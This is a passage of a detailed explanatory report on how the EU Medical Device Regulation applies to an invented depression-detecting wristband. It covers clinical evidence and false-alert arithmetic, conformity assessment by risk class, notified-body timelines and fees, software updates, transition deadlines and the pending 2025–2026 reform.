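To show clinical performance, the maker must compare the band's results with real diagnoses in people like its buyers. If the intended purpose covers adults in general who wear the band at home, a study of students or psychiatric patients would not represent them. An alert is meant to send the wearer to a doctor, so it affects decisions about care, and by the MDCG's reasoning a notified body could well ask for a prospective study. Wearers would use the band for some weeks and then have a diagnostic interview with a clinician who does not know the band's result. The maker would report sensitivity and specificity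 with their margins of error, and show that wearers understand the alerts.

Claim C would also raise the question of whether the therapy works. The natural way to answer it is a controlled trial that compares changes in depression between participants who get the adaptive therapy and those who get something else.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose the maker's study succeeds and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 users, 5%, or 50 people, have depression. The software correctly alerts 45 of them and misses five. It also wrongly alerts 10% of the other 950, which is 95 people. Out of 140 alerts, 45 are right, or 32%. In general, the share of alerts that are right is:

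(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the proportion of users who have the condition. In a study where half the participants are depressed, the same software would be right in 90% of its alerts, and a maker could truthfully quote that figure. The difference comes entirely from who took part. At a prevalence of 5%, the specificity would have to be above 95% for at least half the alerts to be right.

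The next table applies the formula to published error rates, again for 1,000 users of whom 50 have depression. The numbers are rounded. The published rates come from studies with many more depressed participants, so results among buyers could be worse.

| Source of the error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
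| Invented example | 90% | 90% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, all studies | 89% | 93% | 45 | 67 | 40% |
| The same meta-analysis, depressive episodes | 86% | 65% | 43 | 333 | 11% |
| Hehlmann and colleagues, watch data | 83% | 73% | 42 | 257 | 14% |
| PHQ-9 questionnaire | 85% | 85% | 43 | 143 | 23% |

The PHQ-9 questionnaire also produces more false alerts than true ones, so a low share of correct alerts does not by itself rule out a product. Doctors use such screening tests because a second step follows. If everyone the wristband alerts then fills in the PHQ-9, about 38 of the 45 true alerts and 14 of the 95 false ones would remain, and 73% of the remaining alerts would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic. The second step would also raise the number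 of people with depression who are missed from five to 12 out of 50.

Getting no alert from the wristband is also less reassuring than it looks. In the invented example, 99.4% of the 860 people without an alert do not have depression, but neither do 95% of all users. The absence of an alert therefore raises the probability that a user does not have depression by less than five percentage points.

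All these figures are based on one result per person. An app that gives a new result every week has more chances to be wrong. If its errors were independent, an app with a specificity of 90% would give 65% of healthy users at least one false alert within ten weeks. Errors in the same person tend to repeat, so the true figure would be lower, but the maker has to measure specificity over the time people actually wear the band.

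### Differences between groups of users

Software can work well on average but badly for some groups. Optical pulse sensors shine light into the skin, and Hehlmann and colleagues warn that their accuracy and the amount of missing data may vary with skin tone. Their participants were mainly German and Dutch. In the Leiden sample, four out of five were women, and the average age was 22 or 23. Liu and Ning found that 18 of the 23 skin-conductance datasets released since 2018 include recordings from the same model of wristband, so it is also uncertain whether the results hold for other hardware.

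The MDCG asks makers to test software across the whole target population and all intended user groups, and to show that its performance generalises to them. However, a study may include few people from some groups. If 14 of the 140 people with depression in a study have dark skin, the maker can estimate sensitivity for those 14 only to within about 16 percentage points either way, so even a careful maker could miss a serious flaw. Makers can address this by recruiting extra participants from the groups in which the sensors or the model are most likely to fail.

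Even if software is equally sensitive and specific for everyone, its alerts are correct more often in groups where depression is more common. At 90% sensitivity and specificity, half of all alerts are correct in a group where 10% of people have depression, but only 22% are correct in a group where 3% do. Showing both groups the same explanation of what an alert means would mislead at least one of them.

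### Software that changes after approval

A clinical evaluation describes the version the maker tested. The MDCG asks makers to consider a new validation of clinical performance with each release, and to record the reason if they skip it. If a module works independently of the others, the maker can validate it alone. A short justification for skipping validation is enough for a new colour scheme, but not for a retrained model, which may make errors about different people even if its average accuracy stays the same.

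Many developers also want the model to adapt to each wearer, with good reason, because bodies differ so much. In one study that Liu and Ning reviewed, 40 labelled windows from the user raised accuracy on WESAD by 3.4 percentage points. But a model that adapts at home has no single version to validate, so the maker would have to test the method of adaptation on many people, limit how much the model can change, and check that it does not get worse. A particular danger for claim B is that the app may adapt to someone who slowly becomes depressed and treat the depressed state as normal.

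The MDCG suggests using data from connected devices to monitor performance after sale. This works well for crashes and misuse but less well for depression detection, because the maker can count alerts without learning who was depressed, least of all among people who got no alert. To find missed cases, the maker must regularly invite some users without alerts to complete a questionnaire or an interview.

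### The objection about cost

Small makers object that such studies cost too much for software that cannot physically hurt anyone. The sample sizes required support part of this objection. To measure a sensitivity of around 90% to within five percentage points, a maker needs about 140 people with depression. If 5% of buyers have depression, the maker must recruit and interview about 2,800 people. Recruiting patients from a clinic is much cheaper, but it produces the kind of sample that made the model of students and outpatients look more accurate than it was.

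Some cheaper designs fall between these two. The maker could give everyone a questionnaire, then interview all those with a high score and a random sample of the rest, and correct for the sampling. It could accept a margin of ten points, which requires about 35 people with depression. It could share a study with other makers or a university. Article 61 leaves room for these options because the maker proposes and justifies the level of evidence, although it still has to convince its notified body.

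The objection also depends largely on the assumption that the software is low-risk. Under claim B, the band could falsely reassure someone who is ill, and only a study can show how often this happens. Without one, buyers cannot tell whether the band's results are better than guesses. The objection is stronger for software whose mistakes do little harm, such as the hypothetical headache diary.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal would ease requirements mostly for software like the diary. It would count more kinds of data as clinical data and let makers rely more on non-clinical testing. If the new Rule 11 moved the diary to class I, its maker would still need a clinical evaluation, but no notified body would examine it before sale. The wristband's maker would gain little under claim B, because it would still need to compare the wristband's alerts with diagnoses.

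## Conformity assessment step by step

Once the clinical evidence for claim B ("detects signs of depression") is complete, the wristband's maker can put together the case that the device meets the MDR. Besides that evidence, the maker has to show how it develops software, chooses suppliers and handles complaints, and who in the company is responsible for all this.

### What every manufacturer prepares

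A manufacturer needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for running and recording its work. Article 10 lists what the procedures must cover, including risk management, clinical evaluation, suppliers, complaints and incident reports. In a company of six people, a procedure can be as simple as a written rule on who may approve code changes and a log of those approvals. The system must be proportionate to the device's risk class and type, so a well-being app should need less paperwork than a pacemaker. Most companies follow ISO 13485, the quality management standard on the EU's list of harmonised standards.

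The technical documentation is the file on the device itself. Annex II divides it into six parts:

1. a description of the device, with its intended purpose, its risk class and the reasons for that class;
2. the label and instructions;
3. information on design and manufacture, including sites and suppliers;
4. a list of the general safety and performance requirements, showing which ones apply, how the device meets them and where the proof is;
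5. the benefit-risk analysis and the results of risk management;
6. the test results and the clinical evaluation.

For software, the sixth part must summarise all testing before the final release, both inside the company and in real or simulated use. It must cover every hardware configuration and operating system the maker names in its instructions, so a maker that promises support for every recent phone has much more testing to do than one that names ten models.

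Annex III also requires a post-market surveillance plan, in which the maker sets out which data it will collect and which threshold values it will use to reassess the benefits and risks. For claim B, the maker has to decide before launch how many false alarms would be too many.

A company must have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. Under Article 15, this person needs a relevant university degree and a year of experience with medical device regulation or quality systems, or four years of such experience without the degree. They check that the company follows its own procedures before it releases a device, keep the documentation up to date and handle surveillance and incident reports. A company with fewer than 50 employees and no more than 10 million euros in turnover may use an outside expert, who must be "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. According to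 *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the MDR would only require the expert to be "available" and would drop the detailed qualification requirements.

The maker then gives the device a unique device identifier (UDI). One part of the code identifies the model and the other identifies the production run, which for software means the version. An app has no packaging, so the maker shows the UDI on a screen that users can easily find, such as the "about" page. The company registers itself and the device in Eudamed, the EU's device database, which became compulsory for new devices in May 2026. Much of the database is public, so a buyer can check whether a depression app is a registered medical device.

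Finally, the maker signs the EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for the device, and affixes the CE marking. If a notified body took part, its four-digit number appears next to the marking. On a medical device, the number means that someone other than the maker has reviewed the quality system. A class I app normally has the marking without a number.

### What each risk class adds

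Article 52 of the MDR sets the conformity assessment procedure for each device class. The manufacturer of class I software carries out all the steps above and declares conformity itself. No one else reads the file unless an authority asks for it. If a class I device has a measuring function, a notified body checks only that aspect.

From class IIa upwards, the usual route is Annex IX, under which the notified body audits the quality management system and reviews technical documentation. How much documentation it reviews depends on the class. It reviews the documentation of at least one representative device per category of devices the company makes in class IIa, at least one per generic device group (a narrower set of devices with a similar purpose or technology) in class IIb, and every device in class III. Article 52 also allows routes based on production checks, but these suit goods made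 in batches better than an app whose copies are all identical.

| Class | Who assesses the device before sale | Documentation the notified body reads | Safety report after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The manufacturer | None | Surveillance report, updated when necessary |
| IIa | A notified body | A sample, at least one device per category | At least every two years |
| IIb (not implanted) | A notified body | A sample, at least one device per generic group | At least every year |
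| III | A notified body | The file of every device | At least every year, with an evaluation by the notified body |

Sampling helps a company with forty products but not a company with one, because its only product is the sample. The notified body will read the wristband maker's whole file whether the device is in class IIa or class IIb. Whether claim B belongs in IIa or IIb therefore matters less to this maker than the effort spent on the question might suggest. The expensive steps are from class I to class IIa, where the notified body becomes involved, and from class IIb to class III.

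### Claims B and C before a notified body

For claim B, a careful manufacturer plans for class IIb. It looks for a notified body designated to assess this kind of software and asks for a quotation. Under Article 53, the manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. These rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor than it was under the old directives.

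After the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract, auditors examine the quality management system on site. They might trace a complaint from the customer's e-mail to the change in the code to check whether the written procedure matches what people do. They can also visit suppliers, such as the factory that assembles the bands. Meanwhile, reviewers read the technical documentation and send questions. If the manufacturer tested the software on students but wrote "adults" in its intended purpose, they will probably ask about the difference.

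Staff who took no part in the assessment then review it and decide on the certificate. The notified body can restrict the intended purpose to certain groups of patients or require a further clinical study after launch. For the wristband, it might exclude people under 18, or pregnant women if the study included too few of them. The certificate lasts up to five years, and the maker can renew it.

An app with claim C ("treats depression and adapts the therapy to what it detects") is in class III if it adapts the therapy itself. The notified body still audits the quality system, and it also issues a separate certificate for the device's technical documentation. Its clinical specialists write their own assessment of the evidence from the clinical investigation. The maker must write a summary of safety and clinical performance that a lay reader can understand, and the notified body validates it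 before it goes into Eudamed. If a specialist chooses the therapy instead, the software is in class IIa and follows almost the same path as claim B.

### Waiting times and fees

In October 2022, notified bodies told the Commission they had received 8,120 applications under the MDR and issued 1,990 certificates. Both totals have more than doubled since. In the same period, notified bodies most often reported needing 13 to 18 months to certify both a quality system and a product. They blamed much of the delay on incomplete files, while manufacturers blamed slow and unpredictable reviews. Both complaints can be true, because either side can hold up an application, and the totals don't show which side caused more of the delay.

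Fees are harder to compare. Article 50 requires notified bodies to publish their standard fees, but hourly or daily rates help little if a maker cannot tell how many hours the work will take. At an invented rate of 350 euros an hour, 150 hours of audit and review would cost 52,500 euros, equal to the full retail price of 875 wristbands at 60 euros each, before any yearly audit.

The Commission has already acted on both problems, separately from its proposal to change the MDR. It published a draft regulation on notified bodies' procedures on 12 December 2025, four days before the larger proposal. According to Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*, a consultation on the draft closed in January 2026. The Commission adopted the text on 4 May 2026 as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977*, which needed no vote in Parliament.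 It applies from 25 February 2027.

The recitals are blunt about the reasons. Notified bodies took widely varying amounts of time, "often lacking a clear rationale", and their quotations gave manufacturers no reliable idea of the total cost. The regulation sets maximum times for a new certificate:

- 30 days to review the application and sign the contract;
- 120 days to audit the quality system;
- 90 days to assess the product;
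- 20 days to decide and issue the certificate.

Under Annex IX, the audit and the product assessment run in parallel, so the notified body has at most 170 days, or about five and a half months. This limit is not directly comparable with the figure of 13 to 18 months, because it excludes time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions or correct a fault. The notified body may stop the clock once during the application review, four times during the audit, four times during the product assessment and once before the certificate. The two sides agree on the length of each stop, and the regulation sets no maximum. If the maker takes 60 days over each of four rounds of audit questions, 170 days become 410, which is more than 13 months.

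The time limits will still help, because a maker will be able to see whether it or the notified body must act next. A notified body also cannot let a deadline pass and then refuse a certificate for that reason alone. The European Commission set no penalty in the regulation for running late, so enforcement will depend on publicity and on the national authorities that supervise notified bodies.

A notified body's quotation will have to break down the costs of the audit and the documentation review, include the typical cost of surveillance and unannounced audits, and estimate the cost of possible extras. The notified body may quote an hourly fee for an extra only if it cannot predict how long the work will take. If the cost will exceed the estimate by more than 10%, it must warn the maker in advance and explain why. These rules make fees more predictable but do not limit them.

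Each notified body will also have to publish a yearly report on its assessment times and median total cost, the first by 30 April 2028. The first report will make notified bodies look faster than they are, because it covers only assessments completed in 2027 under contracts signed after 25 May 2027, so the slow ones will not be in it yet. Useful comparisons will probably have to wait for the 2029 report.

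The new time limits do not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027. A manufacturer ready to sign in the winter of 2026 can either start at once under the old practice or wait some weeks so that the limits apply. Starting at once is probably right for a start-up that is running out of money.

In *New EU rules* (2026), MedTech Europe, the industry's European association, welcomed the regulation as a meaningful response to long-standing concerns, but called it a short-term measure and said that revising the MDR was the ultimate priority.

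### Surveillance after sale

After certification, the maker must keep collecting and analysing data on how the device performs for as long as people use it. Sources include complaints, published research, data on similar products and the app's own usage records. For claim B, the maker must also look for wearers with depression whom the band did not alert. For devices in class IIa and above, the maker summarises the results in a periodic safety update report, along with its conclusions on benefit and risk, the number of devices sold and an estimate of how many people use them.

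The maker must report a serious incident to the competent authority. An incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to death, to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to a serious threat to public health. An indirect link is enough. The maker has to report immediately, and no later than:

- 2 days after learning of a serious threat to public health;
- 10 days after learning of a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health;
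- 15 days after learning of any other serious incident.

These rules are hard to apply to software that is expected to be wrong some of the time. Suppose a man with depression wears the band for a month, gets no alert and attempts suicide. The software may have worked exactly as the maker described, with a stated sensitivity of 90%, so it is unclear whether this counts as a malfunction. The companion regulation on laboratory tests exempts expected wrong results from individual reports if the maker has documented and quantified them and monitors the trend. The MDR has a similar exemption for expected side effects, but does not mention wrong results. A maker who is unsure must still report within the deadline, so the safe course for the wristband is to report.

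The maker must also report a trend if minor incidents or expected side effects become significantly more frequent or severe, to a degree that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. A phone update that doubled the number of false alarms could qualify.

The notified body audits the company at least once every 12 months and makes at least one unannounced visit every five years. For class IIa and IIb devices, it also keeps reviewing samples of documentation. If a company stops maintaining its files after launch, the auditors will usually notice at the first yearly audit.

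### Software updates that need approval

Most app developers release a new version every few weeks. Under the MDR, some of these versions need approval before release, and the type of certificate determines which ones.

A class III device has a certificate for its own technical documentation. The maker needs approval for any change that could affect the device's safety and performance or its conditions of use. Under claim C, a retrained model would clearly need this approval.

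In classes IIa and IIb, the certificate covers the quality system and a range of devices. Annex IX requires the maker to tell the notified body about any planned "substantial" change to either. The text does not make clear whether retraining a wristband's depression detector is a substantial change to the range, since the company still makes the same wristband. Notified bodies usually settle this in their contracts and procedures, and a maker should ask before signing because the answer will affect its release schedule for years.

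The phrase "significant change" comes from the transitional rules for devices with certificates from the old directives, though many developers use it more broadly. The MDCG's guidance on the phrase includes a flow chart for software. Under this guidance, changed algorithms, new diagnostic functions and new ways of presenting medical data are significant, while bug fixes, security updates and cosmetic changes are not. The guidance was meant for old products, but it is the most detailed list available, and makers of new products use it too. Annex VI makes a similar distinction between software updates that need a new device identifier and those that don't.

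| Update to the wristband's app | New device identifier? | "Significant" under the MDCG's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a security hole | No | No |
| New colours | No | No |
| Retrained detection model | Yes | Yes |
| Weekly summary instead of a live score | Probably | Probably |
| Questionnaire that must confirm an alert | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows list safety improvements of the kind the maker's own risk analysis recommended. The rules do not distinguish between changes that make a device safer and changes that make it worse. Such a distinction would be hard to write into the rules, because developers generally believe their changes are improvements. They can be wrong, as in the Tessa case, where the company running an eating-disorder chatbot added generative AI.

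From 2027, the new procedural regulation will give a notified body 30 days to decide whether a planned change needs further assessment, 90 days for the assessment and 20 days to issue the supplement to the certificate. These limits add up to 140 days, with up to five interruptions allowed during the first two stages. A team that releases every two weeks would produce ten versions in that time.

Developers respond by saving up their changes for one or two large medical releases a year. But a large release is harder to test than a small one, and a model with a known weakness stays in use for months. Developers can also separate the medical module from the rest of the app, so that the meditation exercises or the shop can change every week while the detector stays fixed.

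In an emergency, such as an update that silently switches off the alerts, the maker can still withdraw the function and warn its users straight away. It then has to report this as a field safety corrective action, the MDR's term for a measure to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident with a device already on the market.

For software that changes often, it is better to approve the method of change in advance. In the United States, a maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes which parts of the software will change, how the maker will test each new version and what result it must reach. Updates within the plan then need no new application. The Commission's December 2025 proposal includes the same idea. For the wristband, such a plan could let the maker retrain the detector every quarter as long as sensitivity and specificity on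 a fixed set of interviewed people did not fall. The notified body would have to assess the quality of that test set very carefully, because it would rely on the test set instead of reviewing each version.

### What the reform would change for notified bodies

The larger proposal would amend the MDR itself, but Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on it. For notified bodies, the main change would be fewer routine checks after the first certificate.

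| | Now | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | At most five years, then renewal | No fixed five-year limit |
| Announced surveillance audit | At least every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Unannounced audit | At least once every five years | Only on suspicion |
| Safety report, class IIa | At least every two years | When necessary |
| Safety report, classes IIb and III | At least every year | Every two years |

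Simmons & Simmons also list greater use of remote audits, a right to structured dialogue between manufacturers and notified bodies before and during the assessment, and lower fees for small companies. All notified bodies would have to join a coordination group, which would adopt a code of conduct to make their practices more alike.

The five-year limit was unpopular with industry well before the proposal. *Verordnung (EU) über Medizinprodukte* (2025), a position paper from the Munich chamber of commerce (IHK München), objected to its rigidity and called for published times and fees. It also called for an end to the duty to translate the summary of safety and clinical performance into several languages.

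Ending the five-year limit on certificates may save less than the limit's critics hope, because the European Commission's procedural regulation already simplifies renewal for certificates that expire from 25 November 2027 onwards by restricting what a notified body may ask for. To renew a product certificate, the maker will send a list of changes since the last certification, its latest safety report and clinical evaluation, and a summary of any change in the balance of benefit and risk. The notified body may not repeat the first assessment, and has 90 days for the review and 20 for the decision. Renewal every five years should then be a moderate burden rather than a second certification.

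The proposal would also define "well-established technology" and reduce the requirements for devices that qualify. The MDCG already uses the term for devices with a simple and stable design, a long history on the market and a good safety record, such as sutures, dental fillings and bone screws. A wristband that infers depression from sweat and pulse has almost none of these features, so it would not benefit directly. At most, the change might free some of the reviewers' time for newer products.

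### The dispute over fewer independent checks

BVMed, the German medical technology association, welcomed the Commission's initiative. It sees the reform as a chance to make the rules more practical and ease the burden on small and medium-sized companies without lowering patient safety. It argues that much of the current checking is repetitive, as when assessors examine one comparable product after another.

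The testing organisations disagree about which checks are repetitive. The TÜV-Verband accused the Commission of giving up the precautionary principle. ZWP online (2026), a German dental newspaper, reprinted the association's account of an open letter it sent with other groups of notified bodies to the European Parliament and the member states. In the letter, they ask the legislators to keep yearly audits, unannounced audits without prior suspicion and routine checks of technical documentation. They also argue that a long time on the market does not prove that a product is safe today. This is a fair objection to the clause on well-established technology, since some of the metal-on-metal hips that the Commission itself counts among the old system's failures had been on sale for years.

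The letter's most concrete evidence comes from TÜV Süd, one of the largest notified bodies, which found about 62,000 defects in some 7,300 reviews, or eight to nine per review, and rated 65% of them as relevant to safety. The figures make it hard to argue that manufacturers' files are generally in good order. They do not show how many of the defects could have hurt a patient, and a missing signature on a risk assessment might count as relevant to safety. They also do not separate first assessments, which the reform would keep, from the yearly and unannounced checks in dispute, which it would cut.

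The proposal would oblige notified bodies to give discounts to small and very small companies. In its letter, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, says that about 90% of companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and warns of lost income, bottlenecks and notified bodies leaving the market. Team-NB (2026) supports the aim of more predictable and transparent assessment, but finds the Commission's estimate of the savings unrealistic compared with what notified bodies actually earn. If it is right, the reform will save manufacturers less than the Commission estimates. *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Team-NB urged the legislators in April to restore some of the surveillance requirements.

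Like people who sell audits, Germany's statutory social insurers see possible effects on patient safety from the proposal. Their position paper, Deutsche Sozialversicherung's *Verordnungsvorschlag zur Änderung der Verordnungen (EU) 2017/745 und (EU) 2017/746* (2026), also notes that the proposal would alter more than three quarters of the MDR's articles. The insurers pay for devices and for treating people injured by them, so their interests differ from the auditors'.

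For software, the dispute over unannounced audits matters least. A surprise visit might have caught PIP, but at a software company it will mostly reveal little. Routine review of the documentation matters more, because only someone who compares the files with the product will notice that the model now running on users' wearables is not the one from the clinical study. Limiting that review to cases of suspicion is risky for a depression detector, because its failures rarely raise suspicion when the wearers it wrongly reassures are unlikely to complain.

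The TÜV-Verband has since proposed a compromise in its response to the member states' common position. Manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety would get lighter checks and lower costs, instead of a cut for everyone. This would direct the checks to where the TÜV Süd defects presumably cluster. It would also favour established companies, because a first-time manufacturer such as the wristband's maker has no record and would start with the full programme of audits at full price.

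## Transition deadlines and the pending revision

A first-time manufacturer such as the wristband's maker has to meet the whole MDR before it sells a medical device. Under Article 120, which contains the MDR's transitional provisions, a company that was already selling a medical app before 26 May 2021 may be able to keep selling it until the end of 2028 without an MDR certificate. EU legislators have changed the dates in Article 120 repeatedly.

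### How the dates moved

The European Union adopted the MDR in April 2017, and it was due to apply from 26 May 2020. Devices with a notified body's certificate under the old directives had until May 2024 at the latest to comply, but devices that makers had assessed themselves had no such extension. Most medical apps were self-assessed, because the directives generally put software in class I. Rule 11 was about to move nearly all software into classes that need a notified body, so those apps would have needed a new certificate on the first day. Only in December 2019, five months before the start date, did the legislators issue a correction that gave self-declared devices until May 2024 as well.

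During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals, authorities and device makers were short of staff and supplies, and few could also prepare for a new law. On 23 April 2020, three weeks after the Commission proposed it, Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2020/561, the first amendment to the MDR. It moved the MDR's start date to 26 May 2021 but kept the May 2024 end date, which shortened the transition for older devices from four years to three.

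The transition period turned out to be too short. At the start of 2023, 36 notified bodies were designated under the MDR and another 26 applications for designation were pending. Far fewer certificates had been issued than manufacturers had applied for. According to the recitals of the next amendment, which EU Monitor reproduces, part of the problem was that many manufacturers, especially small and medium-sized ones, were not ready to show that they complied. Health professionals warned that devices would soon run short. Citeline's *Council Of EU Supports Urgent MDR Action By European Commission* describes the ministers' support for emergency measures as the result of an intense year of industry lobbying.

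Regulation 2023/607 took effect on 20 March 2023. It aimed to reduce the risk of shortages through an extension that was "staggered and conditional", in the words of the Council of the EU (2023). The new end dates are:

- 31 December 2027 for devices in class III and most implants in class IIb;
- 31 December 2028 for other devices in classes IIb and IIa, and for class I devices that are sterile or have a measuring function;
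- 31 December 2028 for devices that their makers had declared compliant themselves and that now need a notified body.

For devices with an old certificate, the deadline depends on their class under the MDR, not under the old directive, as the consultancy Emergo by UL (2024) stresses. Self-declared devices have a single deadline whatever their new class, according to the consolidated Article 120 published by the Johner Institute. Oddly, this means that therapy software with an old certificate that is now in class III must have an MDR certificate by the end of 2027, while a self-declared app with the same new class has until the end of 2028, even though no notified body has ever reviewed it.

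For self-declared apps, the deadline has moved from May 2020 to December 2028, more than eight and a half years.

### What an older device must do to qualify

The extension is not automatic. The certification company DQS, in DQS's *Regulation EU 2023/607*, lists the conditions, which apply together:

- the device still complies with the old directive;
- its maker has made no significant change to its design or intended purpose;
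- it poses no unacceptable risk to patients, users or others;
- by 26 May 2024, the maker had an MDR quality management system and had formally applied to a notified body;
- by 26 September 2024, the maker and the notified body had signed a written agreement.

A maker that missed the May 2024 deadline lost the extension and could not sell new units after that date. If a device had a certificate, the certificate also had to be valid on 26 May 2021. A certificate that then expired before the extension took effect counts as valid only if the maker had signed an agreement for an MDR assessment before the expiry date, or if a national authority had allowed the device to stay on the market without a valid certificate.

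DQS also notes that the legislators removed the "sell-off" date. Under the earlier text, shops and distributors would have had to stop selling old stock in May 2025, even if the maker had delivered it on time. The change helps a company with unsold wristbands in a warehouse but does little for an app, since each download is arguably a new unit.

Products in transition, usually called legacy devices, are exempt from much of the MDR but not from its rules on what happens after sale. The maker must collect data on the device, report serious incidents and register. But according to the Johner Institute, the maker does not yet need a person responsible for regulatory compliance to oversee this work. Team-NB's *Where can I find the requirements for legacy devices* refers makers to the guidance in MDCG 2021-25.

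### An app declared as class I before May 2021

Suppose that since 2019 a company has sold an app that scores depression from a questionnaire. Under the old directive, the app was in class I, and the company signed its own declaration of conformity. Under the MDR, the app matches the MDCG's example of depression-scoring software and is in class IIb.

The company, which launched its app in 2019, can keep selling it until 31 December 2028 if it applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed an agreement with that body by September 2024. To sell the app after 2028, it needs an MDR certificate. If it had launched the app in June 2021, it would not qualify for this transition period.

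Next, the company adds a function that estimates mood from the user's voice. Under the MDCG's guidance, a new diagnostic function is a significant change, so the updated version is a new device and needs a certificate before release. The old version keeps its protection as long as the company keeps offering it unchanged. If the company pushes the update to every phone without a certificate, it replaces the protected version with one it may not legally release.

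The company can fix bugs and make other minor changes. It can also narrow the intended purpose, for example from all adults to adults under 65, because the MDCG does not treat a restriction as a significant change. If it wants the voice function, Article 120 allows its application to the notified body to cover a device meant to replace the old one. The company can keep selling the questionnaire app while the notified body assesses the replacement.

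A company that relied on a lenient reading of Rule 11 has a worse problem. It may have concluded in 2021 that its therapy app stayed in class I under the MDR, as some consultants argued was possible, and so signed an MDR declaration without applying to a notified body. If an authority now decides that the app is in class IIa, the company cannot use the transition, because the deadline for applying passed in 2024. A competitor that accepted the higher class early can keep selling until 2028. Devices that stay in class I never had a transition, so every maker had to choose between the two positions, and most had to do so before the MDCG revised its guidance in 2025.

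The invented wristband does not qualify for the transition periods. If its maker launches it in December 2026 under claim B, "detects signs of depression", the maker will have no declaration from before May 2021 and no application from before May 2024. The wristband would not qualify even if it had been sold since 2019 as a relaxation aid under claim A, because a product without a medical purpose never had a declaration under the device directive. The maker needs a certificate before the first sale under claim B.

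### Products without a medical purpose, and the device database

Annex XVI products, such as headsets that stimulate the brain for concentration or gaming, follow a separate calendar. The MDR's requirements have applied to them only since 22 June 2023, six months after the Commission's common specifications took effect. A headset lawfully on sale by then can stay on sale for a time if its maker does not significantly change it. In 2023, after Parliament and the Council had extended the dates for medical devices, the Commission moved the end date for products whose makers carry out a clinical investigation from 22 June 2028 to 31 December 2029. A marked-up text from Pharma Deutschland, a German industry association, shows this change. The Commission also set an end date of 31 December 2028 for products that need a notified body but no clinical investigation. Brain stimulators are in class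 III, so their makers will usually need an investigation and have the later date.

The Eudamed database was late for a different reason. The legislators wanted it ready when the MDR began to apply, but the Commission could not finish all six modules in time, and under the original rules none would become compulsory until all of them worked. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (2024) allowed each module to become compulsory separately. The modules for companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance did so on 28 May 2026, and makers then had until 28 November 2026 to enter devices that were already on sale. The modules for incident reports and clinical investigations come later. Even a self-declared app from 2019 has to appear in Eudamed, so an entry does not mean that anyone has examined the device.

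The dates for a maker of software or wearables, in order, are:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2017 | The MDR enters into force |
| 26 May 2020 | Original start date, postponed because of COVID-19 |
| 26 May 2021 | The MDR applies; a self-declared device needs a declaration from before this date to qualify for the transition |
| 22 June 2023 | The MDR's requirements start for Annex XVI products |
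| 26 May 2024 | Last day for makers of older devices to apply to a notified body and have an MDR quality system |
| 26 September 2024 | Last day for them to sign the agreement |
| 28 May 2026 | Four Eudamed modules become compulsory |
| 28 November 2026 | Last day to register devices already on sale |
| 31 December 2027 | Transition ends for class III devices and most class IIb implants with old certificates |
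| 31 December 2028 | Transition ends for other older devices, including self-declared apps, and for Annex XVI products without a clinical investigation |
| 31 December 2029 | Transition ends for Annex XVI products with a clinical investigation |

### Where the reform stands

Pressure for a deeper revision grew during the extensions. Parliament called for one in a resolution of October 2024, and several member states followed in December, as Cyprus's health minister recalled in Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*. The Commission published its proposal on 16 December 2025. Readers can follow its progress on Parliament's website under procedure number 2025/0404(COD) (Amand-Eeckhout).

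The member states' experts discussed the proposal's aims in January, February and March 2026 and began reviewing it article by article on 23 March. After four full-day meetings they had almost finished a first reading, but the Council of the EU (2026) reported in June that the text needed more work before ministers could agree on it.

Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the revision in early December 2026, as reported in Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. On 8 December, health ministers meeting in Brussels approved a "general approach", the Council's mandate for negotiating with Parliament (SigmaLive, *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ*, 2026). Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, drafted the compromise text, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026).

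The Commission had proposed to end the routine renewal of certificates every five years, but the Council kept renewal for high-risk devices. Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform* calls this a missed chance to cut bureaucracy. Germany, France and Denmark had pushed for full abolition, which they estimated would save around 227 million euros a year. Under the Council's text, the wristband's maker would still have to renew a class III certificate for claim C, "treats depression and adapts the therapy to what it detects". Whether it would have to renew a class IIb certificate for claim B depends on which devices the final text exempts. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband objected to the loosening of the rules, including weaker safety requirements for AI.

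Parliament as a whole still has to endorse the committee's position, by a vote or by raising no objection. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then work out a common text with the Commission's help. Both institutions adopt it formally, and the EU publishes it in all its official languages. Any preparation time the final text allows begins only after publication.

The Commission at first expected the new rules to be adopted and to apply by the second quarter of 2027, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. That now looks optimistic, because Parliament and the Council are unlikely to begin negotiating before early 2027 and the proposal changes most of the MDR's articles. Earlier changes give little guidance, since the two institutions needed ten weeks for the 2023 extension, which dealt with little besides dates, and four and a half years for the MDR itself. Adoption late in 2027 seems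 plausible, with many of the changes applying some time afterwards. A company planning a product launch should assume the current rules.

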